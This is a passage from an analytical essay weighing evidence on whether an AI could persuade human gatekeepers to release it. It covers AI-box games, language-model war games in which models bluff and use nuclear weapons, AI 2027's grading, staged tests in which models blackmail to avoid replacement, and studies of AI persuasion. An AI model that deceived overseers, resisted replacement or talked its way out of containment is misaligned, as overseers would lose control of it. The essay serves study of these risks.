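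A sceptic might also complain that the experiment is rigged, since a release counts in favour of the escape argument while defenders can explain away a refusal by saying that a superintelligence would have done better. Yudkowsky did accept that the games could go against him, writing that if the AI's side had turned out to have no chance, "that would have been a fair answer to the question". By Bayes' rule, if a release is evidence for the escape argument, a refusal must be at least some evidence against it, though the two may differ in strength.

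Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a capable AI could persuade a committed gatekeeper to release it. Suppose also that a human playing the AI would win 10 per cent of the time if a capable AI could do this, and 1 per cent of the time if it could not. With these invented numbers, one release raises the estimate from 50 per cent to 91, while one refusal lowers it only to 48. Someone who becomes much more confident because of the three releases should therefore become slightly less confident because of the two refusals.

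### Conceding a game and breaching a duty

A player who concedes loses a few dollars and perhaps some pride, whereas an engineer who releases a dangerous system could lose a career and put other people at risk. The rules also give the gatekeeper the right to release the AI, so doing so within the story isn't a breach of duty.

Players may also concede for reasons that have no equivalent at work, such as boredom or a wish to see what happens. If such reasons add 20 percentage points to the chance of a release whether or not the hypothesis is true, the chances in the calculation above become 30 and 21 per cent, and a release raises the probability of the hypothesis from 50 per cent to only 59. A release is therefore strong evidence only if players rarely concede without being persuaded.

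Defenders of the experiment can answer that the game is also easier for the gatekeeper than the job would be. The player has to hold out for only one evening, needs no reason to refuse, and knows that the AI's promises are empty. For the first two gatekeepers, conceding meant admitting to a mailing list that they had been wrong. A real gatekeeper who comes to believe that releasing the AI is right may no longer feel a duty to refuse.

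I find it hard to say which set of differences is larger — but that is exactly what a further test could measure.

 

One variant on Yudkowsky's list of possible future tests would be closer to a real breach, because the gatekeeper could physically free the AI but would have no right to. He left that variant for others to run.

### Repeated attempts and runs of refusals

A small chance of success can add up over repeated attempts, as it did over the 200 gatekeepers in the earlier example. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

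1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63,

or about 63 per cent.

It is doubtful, however, that the attempts are independent, and the chance of success depends heavily on whether they are. Suppose the 1 per cent arises because one person in 100 always gives way and the rest never do. A hundred attempts on a single randomly chosen gatekeeper then have a 1 per cent chance of success, the same as one attempt, because anyone who refuses once will always refuse. One attempt on each of 100 randomly chosen people still has about a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. Real gatekeepers would fall somewhere between these cases, and an AI that learned from its failures would have a better chance in later attempts.

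The reverse calculation asks how much a run of refusals can prove. If nobody releases the AI in *n* independent games, the 95 per cent upper bound on the release rate is the value of *p* at which such a run would have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large.

It therefore takes about 300 refusals with no releases to bound the rate at 1 per cent. That rate could still be too high for a system that gets many attempts. To keep the chance of any release in 100 independent attempts below 5 per cent, the rate per attempt must be below about 0.05 per cent, and showing that would take nearly 6,000 refusals. Even then, the bound would apply only to AI players and gatekeepers like those in the sample, so refusals to human players would not bound the success rate of a superintelligence.

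### What a better experiment would need

Researchers could fix many of these problems without knowing anything about superintelligence. They could register the number of games, the rules and the analysis in advance, and report every game, so that nobody could stop after unfavourable results or leave out uninteresting ones. They could also recruit several AI players, and sample gatekeepers from the people whose behaviour matters, such as engineers who approve access to computer systems, instead of relying on volunteers who want to prove a point.

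The gatekeepers would also need something substantial to lose. Yudkowsky made sure that his later opponents could afford their stakes, which protected them but means that losing may not have hurt them much. A large bonus for holding out would be more ethical than a large fine for giving in. Public questioning like Finney's would show how committed each gatekeeper was beforehand. Independent judges could read the transcripts in confidence and check that each release was voluntary and within the rules.

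Controlled studies of persuasion already use some of these methods. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four preregistered experiments in which software randomly assigned people, as they arrived, to a human persuader, an AI persuader or an AI that discussed a neutral topic. The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a human or a machine, and they disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-generated text out of the human conversations.

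A neutral conversation would be an especially useful control in an AI-box experiment. Some gatekeepers would talk for two hours with an AI player who never argued for release, but they could still end the game by letting the AI out, as in the other games. Researchers could use the share who did so to estimate how often people concede without being persuaded, and subtract that from the release rate in the other games.

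## War games, written scenarios and staged tests

War games, like AI-box experiments, involve real people making choices in an invented situation. Players act as leaders or commanders in a conflict, usually on opposing teams, and adjudicators tell them the results of their moves. Governments and armed forces use these games to think about wars they have never fought. Analysts of AI risk also have few past cases to study, and they use war games alongside written scenarios, which describe one possible future in detail, and staged tests, which place an AI model in an invented situation designed to reveal a particular behaviour.

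### What a war game can show

Practitioners generally claim that a war game exposes options and misunderstandings nobody had anticipated, not that it predicts what will happen. Suppose one team moves warships to reassure an ally, and the other team mistakes this for the start of an attack. An analyst who writes both sides' moves can easily miss the problem because they know what each side intends. A single game is enough to reveal it, but can't show how often real governments would make the same mistake.

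Some political scientists go further and treat war games as evidence about how leaders behave. According to a review published by ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, their case rests on ecological validity, meaning how closely behaviour in a test matches behaviour in the real world. They claim that games are more immersive than other methods, that elite players resemble real decision-makers more than survey respondents do, and that players interact as real leaders would and face the consequences of their own decisions.

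A war game can have all these advantages over a questionnaire and still be very different from a real crisis. Players know that no real cities are at stake, so they may take a risk to see what happens, just as an AI-box gatekeeper might concede out of curiosity. They may also be more careful than they would be in a real crisis, because colleagues are watching and nobody is exhausted or frightened.

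There are also usually few games, because experienced officials have little time to play them. Players react to one another, so a game with twenty players produces only one outcome. Even if ten independent games all ended without nuclear use, the formula used earlier for runs of refusals would give a 95 per cent upper bound of about 26 per cent on the rate of nuclear use in games of that kind.

The designers can also influence the result. An article in Lawfare points out that an outside group, the adjudicators, drives the play alongside the players. It warns that, in the worst case, adjudicators could steer a game towards the result a sponsor wants in order to justify a programme. Honest rulings also shape a game. If an adjudicator rules that a blockade has worked, the rest of the game is about what follows a successful blockade. The article recommends running war games as controlled experiments.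 Researchers can then compare versions that differ in one respect, although the stakes are still unreal.

### Language models as leaders

Language models make war games much cheaper to repeat. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had models run invented nations in a simulated conflict. Most of the models escalated, some fell into arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The escalations were sudden and followed no reliable pattern. Those models are now several generations old, but newer ones have also escalated in similar games.

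In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, announced an intended action and then privately chose its actual one. Both sides moved at the same time and had 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally a random accident replaced the chosen action with a more extreme one, and only the model that had chosen the action knew it was an accident.

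At least one side made nuclear threats or displays in every game. The table gives the percentage of appearances in which each model went further.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons or went beyond that level | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79 | 7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64 | 14 |

Accidents caused both of the all-out wars that make GPT-5.2 look worst in the last column. In one, it had chosen what the game called an "Expanded Nuclear Campaign", and the accident rule turned this into full strategic war. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once. No model chose any of the eight options that involved conceding something, even when it was losing.

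Deadlines seem to have made a large difference to GPT-5.2. It crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne concludes that a model that looks safe under one time limit can become dangerous under another. He acknowledges that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so the tournament can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of other features of those scenarios.

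Each model's percentage comes from only 14 appearances, counting both sides of the game against itself. GPT-5.2's 64 per cent is 9 out of 14, with an exact 95 per cent confidence interval of about 35 to 87 per cent, while Claude's 86 per cent has an interval of about 57 to 98 per cent. The intervals overlap a good deal, so another tournament could easily rank the models differently.

The script also influenced what the models did. Payne gave the leaders personalities, and the briefing described one as unpredictable. He calls Gemini "The Madman" and quotes several passages in which a player treats its unpredictable reputation as an asset. According to his footnote, one of these passages comes from Claude, playing the unpredictable leader in a game against itself. A model that follows its briefing in this way is behaving like an actor, and it is hard to tell how much of the behaviour comes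 from the model and how much from the role.

Payne found that the models often announced one action and took another. At low levels of conflict, Claude did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time, but at higher levels it usually went further than it had said it would. This shows that the model can use a misleading signal to gain an advantage. However, players had to give a public signal and a private action separately, which invited them to bluff. The models were also bluffing other models, so the result does not show whether they could have deceived a person.

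### Asking the same question five times

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026), a larger study, had different results. It tested eight models with multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. The researchers varied the country that the model was advising and, in the crisis scenarios, sometimes added sentences about a threat to the country's survival. They asked every version five times with the options in random order and collected about 380,000 answers.

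In the crisis scenarios, the models recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 per cent of answers and nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model. All five answers to the same question agreed only 43 per cent of the time, and for 24 per cent of the questions a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A researcher who asked each question only once could therefore have reported a chance answer as the model's policy.

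The models' answers also varied by country. They chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and in about 10 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines and some of the variation in answers may be appropriate. It is still a reason against drawing conclusions about real countries from games with invented ones, such as Rivera's and Payne's.

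GPT-5.2 took part in both 2026 studies, so it is worth asking why it used nuclear weapons in most of Payne's games and almost never in the benchmark. Part of the reason is that the benchmark counts answers and Payne counts games. His games lasted about 16 turns on average, and if a model had an independent 2 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn, it would do so in

1 − 0.98¹⁶ ≈ 0.28,

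or about 28 per cent of games. That is still well short of 64. The remaining gap could come from an opponent that hits back, from the deadlines or from a longer list of options with more nuclear steps on it. The two studies differ in all of these ways at once, so they can't show which one matters.

Jensen and colleagues checked their own list of options by repeating a sample of questions and letting the models answer "None of the above" and propose something else. In arms control, where the original choice was to cooperate or not, 14 of 24 answers rejected both options, and all 14 proposed cooperating on conditions. In the main study, two models had refused to cooperate about 70 per cent of the time. They may have chosen conditional cooperation in some of those cases if the list had included it.

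Neither study shows how a government would act. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will remain in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so a model would influence those decisions through analysis and advice. An official might follow the advice, ignore it or ask again. The studies give a defence ministry good reason to test the system it intends to use, with the instructions and documents it will have in practice, and to ask it the same question more than once.

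It would also help to know what people do in the same situation, because a high rate of escalation could reflect the models or a game that pushes any player towards war. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, but they cite a simulated US–China crisis in which Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts. That simulation had no nuclear options, so it doesn't show whether experts would have held back in Payne's game.

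### AI 2027, a scenario with dates

A written scenario has no players, so its writers have no opponent who can surprise them. It can still be tested if it includes claims that people can check later. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) is such a scenario. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own AI research, which leads to superintelligence. The story has two endings, a "slowdown" and a "race". In the race ending, the AI deceives world leaders and eventually kills everyone.

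The five authors wrote AI 2027 one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. They describe their aim as predictive accuracy. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland, one of the five, says they wanted the scenario to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail. He accepts that vaguer statements are more likely to be true, a point people overlook when they commit the conjunction fallacy. The authors later clarified that 2027 had been their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, and that their medians were somewhat later.

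In early 2026, the authors' organisation, AI Futures Project, compared the scenario's claims about 2025 with what had happened. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives each quantity a "pace of progress", where 1 means that progress matched the scenario and 0.5 means that it was half as fast. The overall pace was about 0.65. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, the authors had expected the best score to rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5 per cent.

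The overall figure depends a lot on how the predictions are averaged. Of the 15 predictions, 7 were about computing power. To keep these from dominating, the graders combined the predictions within each category and then averaged the categories, which gave results between 58 and 66 per cent. Treating all 15 predictions equally gives a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84. The graders' reason for using categories is sensible, but someone who preferred the other method could call the scenario considerably more accurate from the same observations.

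One grade also depends on which prediction the graders use. The authors' published graph of how long a coding task AI systems could complete contained an error. Progress was 0.66 times as fast as the line on that graph but 1.04 times as fast as a central trajectory from the model that was supposed to produce the line. The graders relied on their own estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research, and had since lowered their estimate of the starting level. AI Futures Project explains all this openly, so readers can disagree, but the authors made some of the measurements as well as the predictions.

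In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put progress at roughly 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace in August, up from 65 per cent earlier in the year. Kokotajlo uses about 75 per cent as a single figure. The score rose partly because they dropped old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, which had been a weak point. They also report that "China Wakes Up", the part of the plot set in mid-2026, had not happened, since as far as they knew China had not merged its AI projects into one.

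A more basic criticism is that good benchmark scores would be far from enough to make the scenario happen. In Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian report based on a Guardian article, the risk expert Malcolm Murray says that AI would need many more practical skills for a scenario like this to come true. He also expects the enormous inertia of the real world to delay any complete change in society. If he's right, benchmark scores and revenue could follow the scenario closely for years while its final events remain far off.

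### What the early score leaves open

*AI 2027* has two endings that start from roughly the same premises, and humanity survives in only one of them. Both include the same predictions for 2025, so the accuracy of those predictions can't show which ending is more likely.

The grade can still be evidence for the scenario as a whole against slower alternatives. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a reader gives the scenario a 10 per cent chance and thinks early results like these would be twice as likely if it were true as if it were false. The odds rise from 1:9 to 2:9, a probability of about 18 per cent, so the reader's confidence nearly doubles but the scenario remains unlikely.

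Much of the disagreement is about how to interpret the early measurements. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that two people can expect the same benchmark scores but disagree about when AI will reach human level, because one considers benchmarks weaker evidence of it. Better scores won't settle that dispute. They also reveal little about a system's goals. A LessWrong commenter on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* objected that the authors can grade predictions about revenue and benchmarks, but nobody can grade a claim that a model is aligned until something goes wrong.

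Kokotajlo does have a track record outside this scenario. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praises his 2021 forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*, for getting nearly everything right. The blog belongs to Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, so this isn't an independent review, but it lists several misses. One was a predicted rise in AI-generated propaganda that didn't happen. For anyone interested in persuasion, this miss matters more than the successes, because Kokotajlo got that part wrong even though he forecast AI progress well in general.

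A scenario is easier to learn from when someone with a different view makes predictions for the same period. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), whose author thinks *AI 2027* is "way off", predicts that by the end of 2027 nothing particularly scary will have happened and AI will still not be meaningfully improving itself. "Particularly scary" is open to argument, but the second prediction conflicts with the central step in the scenario's plot, whereas a forecast of company revenue might have been compatible with it.

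### Staged tests and the ape-language comparison

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's model lies to its makers in "a few rigged demos", a harsh but recognisable description of staged tests. The best-known real example is *Agentic Misalignment*, a study Anthropic published in 2025. Its researchers gave models from several developers a role in a fictional company, with a goal and access to email. They arranged for the model to discover that the company planned to replace it or had aims that conflicted with the model's goal. Models from every developer sometimes responded with harmful acts such as blackmail. The researchers had seen no such case in real use, and they had deliberately left the models few harmless ways to succeed.

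This is an existence proof, and the rate in the test isn't the rate in ordinary use. Roughly,

P(harmful act in use) = P(such a situation arises) × P(harmful act | such a situation),

and the test estimates only the second factor, assuming that the model would behave the same way if the situation were real. Suppose it is 50 per cent, and that one deployment in a million leads to a comparable situation. The harmful act then occurs in one deployment in two million. That is very rare for any one user, but a developer with 100 million deployments should expect about 50 cases.

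In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute criticise the wider research on "scheming", meaning the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals. They compare this research with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. They think the ape researchers attributed human traits to the animals too readily, relied too much on anecdotes and description, and lacked a strong theory. They warn that research on scheming risks repeating these mistakes.

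In research on ape language, a chimpanzee named Nim learned to make many signs. The psychologist Herbert Terrace at first thought Nim was combining them into sentences. When he studied the videotapes, he found that many of Nim's signs followed what his teachers had just signed, so the teachers had supplied much of what looked like language. In a staged test of an AI model, the researchers likewise write the emails, the threat to the model and the secret that makes blackmail possible. A reader who sees only the model's reply may credit the model with a plan that the researchers largely wrote.

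A model that reasons about avoiding replacement may want to survive, or it may be continuing a story. Kutasov and colleagues suggest the second explanation for Claude, which they think took the situation for the opening of a dramatic story. Both explanations fit the transcript, but they predict different things. If the model is protecting itself, the behaviour should largely disappear when nobody threatens to replace it, and should persist in a duller setting. If it is continuing a story, the duller setting should make more difference. Testing predictions like these would help supply the theory that Summerfield and colleagues find missing.

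Researchers who run staged tests can reply that they want to find failures before they occur in use. If they waited for natural cases, they would learn of blackmail only after a model had blackmailed someone. Developers can also use a test to measure whether a fix works, as Kutasov and colleagues did when they reduced Claude's blackmail rate with further training. Models have another advantage over chimpanzees as subjects, because a researcher can rerun the same situation a thousand times and change one sentence of it.

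That is a good reason to run the tests, but it doesn't answer the criticism. A developer can fix a failure without knowing whether a survival motive or a familiar plot caused it, but it's hard to predict where else the failure will appear without knowing the cause. Good results can also mislead. In the Anthropic study, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed much less often when it wrote that it thought it was in a test. A model that passes may therefore have recognised the test, in which case it might not behave as well in real work.

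### Four questions to ask of an exercise

Suppose a company announces that, in an exercise, its model talked an employee into giving it wider access to the company's computers. Four questions would help a reader decide how much to conclude from this.

1. Could it have come out otherwise? If the organisers kept the conversation going until the employee agreed, or would have said nothing about a refusal, the result was nearly certain in advance and is weak evidence. It helps if they wrote down beforehand what would count as a failure.
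2. Did anyone repeat it? To estimate how often the model would succeed, the company needs to try other employees and report the refusals, and also to run the model again with the same instructions, since its arguments may change from one run to the next.
3. Who chose the options? An employee who may only approve or refuse a request might approve it. At work, the same person could ask a colleague, grant access for an hour or put off the decision until Monday.
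4. How closely does it resemble the real case? The employee should have the authority to grant such access at work, believe that the access is real and have something to lose by granting it. It also matters whether anyone told the model to ask for access. If someone did, the exercise is evidence about the model's ability to persuade and says very little about whether it would try.

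## How persuasive AI systems have been shown to be

Controlled experiments, in which an AI talks to hundreds or thousands of people and can fail with any of them, are much better evidence of persuasive ability than one exercise with one employee. Researchers have measured how far AI systems change people's opinions, whether people then act differently, and how the systems compare with skilled humans.

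### How researchers measure persuasion

In most of the experiments, as described earlier, software randomly assigns people to a persuader or a neutral control conversation. Before and afterwards, they rate their agreement with a statement, such as a proposal for government policy, on a scale from 0 to 100. In its simplest form,

persuasive effect = average final rating after persuasion − average final rating after the control conversation.

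Because participants are randomly assigned to conversations, the two groups should be alike on average at the start. The control conversation accounts for changes unrelated to the persuader's arguments, such as people thinking harder about the statement the second time they see it.

An average effect of 10 points could mean that everyone moved 10 points, or that one person in ten moved 100 and the rest didn't move. These cases can't be distinguished from the average alone, which matters for the escape argument because a gatekeeper who is firmly against releasing an AI would have to move a long way. If individual shifts follow a bell curve with an average of 13 points and a standard deviation of 15, about 1 person in 1,000 moves by 60 points or more. With the same average and a standard deviation of 25, about 30 in 1,000 do.

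### AI against expert humans

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of its four experiments, AI systems and humans tried to change people's opinions on ten British policy questions. The participants were paid volunteers recruited online, and a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The AI persuaders included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

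| Human persuaders | Number of persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The researchers tried hard to make the human competition strong. The tournament began with 1,154 people, and about the top tenth went on to face the AI. The canvassers had each held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. The debaters chose the ten issues, could spend about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Even so, the best individual result for any debater or online worker was 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI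 average.

In the second experiment, 43 of the debaters came back for about eight hours of coaching. They practised against the AI that had beaten them, saw how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and could look up what the AI would have written at any point. They then made 54 per cent more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance. Compared with the AI conversations in the same experiment, they trailed by 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 afterwards, though part of that narrowing seems to come from a slightly weaker result for the AI.

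AI has not always had this advantage. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* summarises an earlier meta-analysis of 121 experiments, in which Huang and Wang found no difference between AI and human communicators in their influence on attitudes or behaviour. The newer result is good evidence that AI can persuade people better than experts can, at least in typed conversations between strangers.

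### The volume of information

The elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. The researchers therefore tested a version of the AI limited to roughly the debaters' length and speed. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (95 per cent confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

The restriction also cut the number of checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect, while the average number of accurate claims accounted for 75 per cent. Participants were poor at noticing false claims, since the share of claims that were false had almost no relation to whether they thought their partner had lied.

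An earlier and larger set of experiments pointed to the same explanation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues. Models told to use facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Giving the model personal information about the participant added less than half a point. The more persuasive settings also tended to produce less accurate claims. But telling one model to invent evidence did not make it more persuasive, so the errors may be a by-product of making so many claims.

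Hackenburg and colleagues also found that a conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a single written message from the same model. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) reported two studies in which neither interactive messages nor messages tailored to the reader were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Both teams found that tailoring adds little, but their results on conversation conflict.

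The claim that volume explains AI's lead is well supported but not settled. The restriction changed both the length and the speed of the AI's messages, so we can't tell which mattered more. The researchers also don't know why more claims persuade more. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person, or people might take the number of claims as a sign of a strong case. A gatekeeper might learn to disregard the number of claims, but it would be harder to guard against a system that keeps going until it finds the right argument.

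The result also suggests that an organisation could probably reduce a confined AI's advantage by limiting how much and how quickly it writes. The AI would still be persuasive, since the restricted version did about as well as coached debating champions.

### Firm views and weak ones

AI systems appear to persuade people less on questions where many already have firm views. Before the 2024 US presidential election, Lin and colleagues had models argue for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in short conversations. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the 2,306 American participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them. Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that support for the candidate the model argued for rose by about 2 to 3 points out of 100. In a similar experiment on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, the effects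 reached double digits.

The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points, roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020, according to *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025). David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that a couple of points was "not a huge effect". A shift of a few points could decide a close election, but a gatekeeper who moved from 5 to 9 on a scale of willingness to release an AI would still refuse.

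These experiments differed from the British studies in their models and conversation lengths as well as in the firmness of people's opinions, so the comparison is only suggestive. It does at least show that an average from policy questions can't be applied to a question on which someone has already taken a side.

### From opinions to actions

To release an AI, a gatekeeper has to act, and changing their opinion may not be enough to make them do so. In the fourth experiment of *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Their persuader was either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers increased it by 6.6 pence.

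The AI was thus more than three times as effective as the canvassers, but this ratio is uncertain because it divides by the canvassers' own effect, which has a confidence interval of 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The gap of 14.7 pence between the AI and the canvassers is more certain, with an interval of 11.3 to 18.1 pence.

AI systems can also get people to sign petitions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues had models talk to 14,779 British adults about one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to another website and enter their real name and email address. A persuasive conversation raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

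The conversations that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the correlation between the two effects was only 0.05, but with so few points the 95 per cent interval is about −0.47 to 0.55, so a moderate link is possible. A comparison of eight persuasion strategies is more informative. Providing information about the issue changed opinions most but produced the fewest signatures, raising the share who signed by 16.2 percentage points, compared with 23.7 for the strategy that produced the most.

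In an exploratory analysis, Hackenburg and colleagues found that opinions changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already had. This suggests that an AI could more easily get a gatekeeper to act if the gatekeeper were already sympathetic than if they were firmly opposed.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found a different gap between what people believe and what they would do. They recruited 3,996 Americans, each to discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. In the first of four experiments, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. There was no control conversation because earlier experiments of this kind had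 found almost no change in people who talked about something else.

The fourth experiment used newer models and also asked participants to write a social media post about the theory and say how likely they were to share it. When Claude Opus 4.6 argued for the theory, belief rose by 23.2 points, but the share of people who said they would post in favour of it rose by only 8.8 points, which was not statistically significant. When models argued against the theories, that share fell by 23.9 points. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more cautious about spreading claims that may be false because doing so can damage their reputation. An engineer who released an AI would also have to answer for it to other people.

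People follow an AI's advice quite readily when shopping. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) let 2,012 regular readers choose a free e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the books were secretly sponsored. Among people using an ordinary search page that put sponsored books near the top, 22.4 per cent chose one. The share was little higher, at 26.8 per cent, with a chatbot that only listed those books first, but it rose to 61.2 per cent when the researchers told the chatbot to promote them.

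Participants could then swap their book for one dollar. Between 61 and 70 per cent of each group did so, with no significant differences between groups. The chatbot strongly influenced which free book people chose, but it did not measurably change how many gave up a dollar to keep it. The chatbot wasn't trying to talk anyone out of taking the dollar, so the experiment doesn't show that it would have failed. Still, getting someone to choose one free book over another takes much less persuasion than getting them to accept a loss.

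### How long the effects last

Most of the change in people's opinions fades. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports a follow-up in September 2026, in which 2,782 of the participants rated the same policy statements again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Participants in the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave.

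After a month, much more of the effect remains. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36 to 42 per cent of it was left in 2025, and Vargiu and Nai report about a third for Lin's election experiment. If an effect kept shrinking to 40 per cent of its previous size every month, then after ten months the fraction left would be

0.4¹⁰ ≈ 0.0001,

or practically nothing. In the September follow-up, about a seventh remained. Opinions therefore seem to drift back quickly at first and more slowly later, although the figures come from different models and different issues.

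How much this fading protects a gatekeeper depends on how soon they can release the AI. If one person can release it at the end of a conversation, it doesn't matter that they would have changed their mind by the following month. If a release takes a week and requires a second signature, some of the effect will have faded before anything happens. However, an AI that talks to the same engineer every day might be able to renew the effect as fast as it fades.

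### Warnings and corrections

A real gatekeeper would probably know that the AI might try to persuade them. In the experiments, warning participants of this helped only somewhat. Salvi and colleagues told some participants in advance that the chatbot would promote certain books and labelled each of those books "Sponsored". Even so, 55.5 per cent chose one, compared with 61.2 per cent without the warning and labels. The difference was not statistically significant, but judging by the published standard errors, the true drop could be as large as about 12 points.

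DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, tested a more pointed warning. They had ChatGPT talk to 2,144 Americans and try to correct an economic misconception each of them held. Some were told beforehand that the model was biased against their political party. The warning reduced ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 28 per cent. However, ChatGPT was right in this experiment, and a warning might be more effective against an AI with a weak case.

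Correcting people afterwards worked better. After the model without safeguards had argued for a conspiracy theory, Costello and colleagues told participants that it had misled them and had another AI rebut its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to below where it had started. An organisation could apply this by requiring a gatekeeper to discuss any request for access with someone who hasn't been talking to the AI. That person may not know which claims are false, though, whereas the second AI in the experiment rebutted them one by one.

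### How far this is from a gatekeeper

The participants in these experiments were paid volunteers. Most had no strong commitment to the position the AI argued against, and they risked little by giving way. Like the players in the AI-box games, they had no job at stake and did not have a trained gatekeeper's duty to refuse.

Both 2026 papers on donations and petitions list higher-stakes behaviour as a subject for future research. Such behaviour would be difficult to study ethically, but the AI-box experiment proposed earlier, with engineers as gatekeepers and a large bonus for holding out, would be a step towards studying it.

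In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that an AI agent had pressured a software maintainer, who refused to comply. This one case is as hard to generalise from as a single AI-box game in which the AI was released.

Some evidence suggests that opposition alone does little to protect people from persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 48 per cent of participants who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, compared with between 24 and 34 per cent for the different groups of human persuaders. In the first of the conspiracy experiments, 7 per cent of people moved at least 40 points towards the theory. But those people had chosen a theory they were unsure about, and many opponents of a British policy may never have given it much thought. A gatekeeper's refusal should be firmer if the organisation has explained the reasons for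 it and people have rehearsed it.

Like the AI-box games, the experiments leave out advantages a real AI might have, such as months of contact and the chance to wait for a gatekeeper who is tired or has a grievance. The harder typical gatekeepers are to persuade, the more the outcome depends on unusually vulnerable ones, whom experiments designed to measure averages are likely to miss.

### Why a test gives a lower bound

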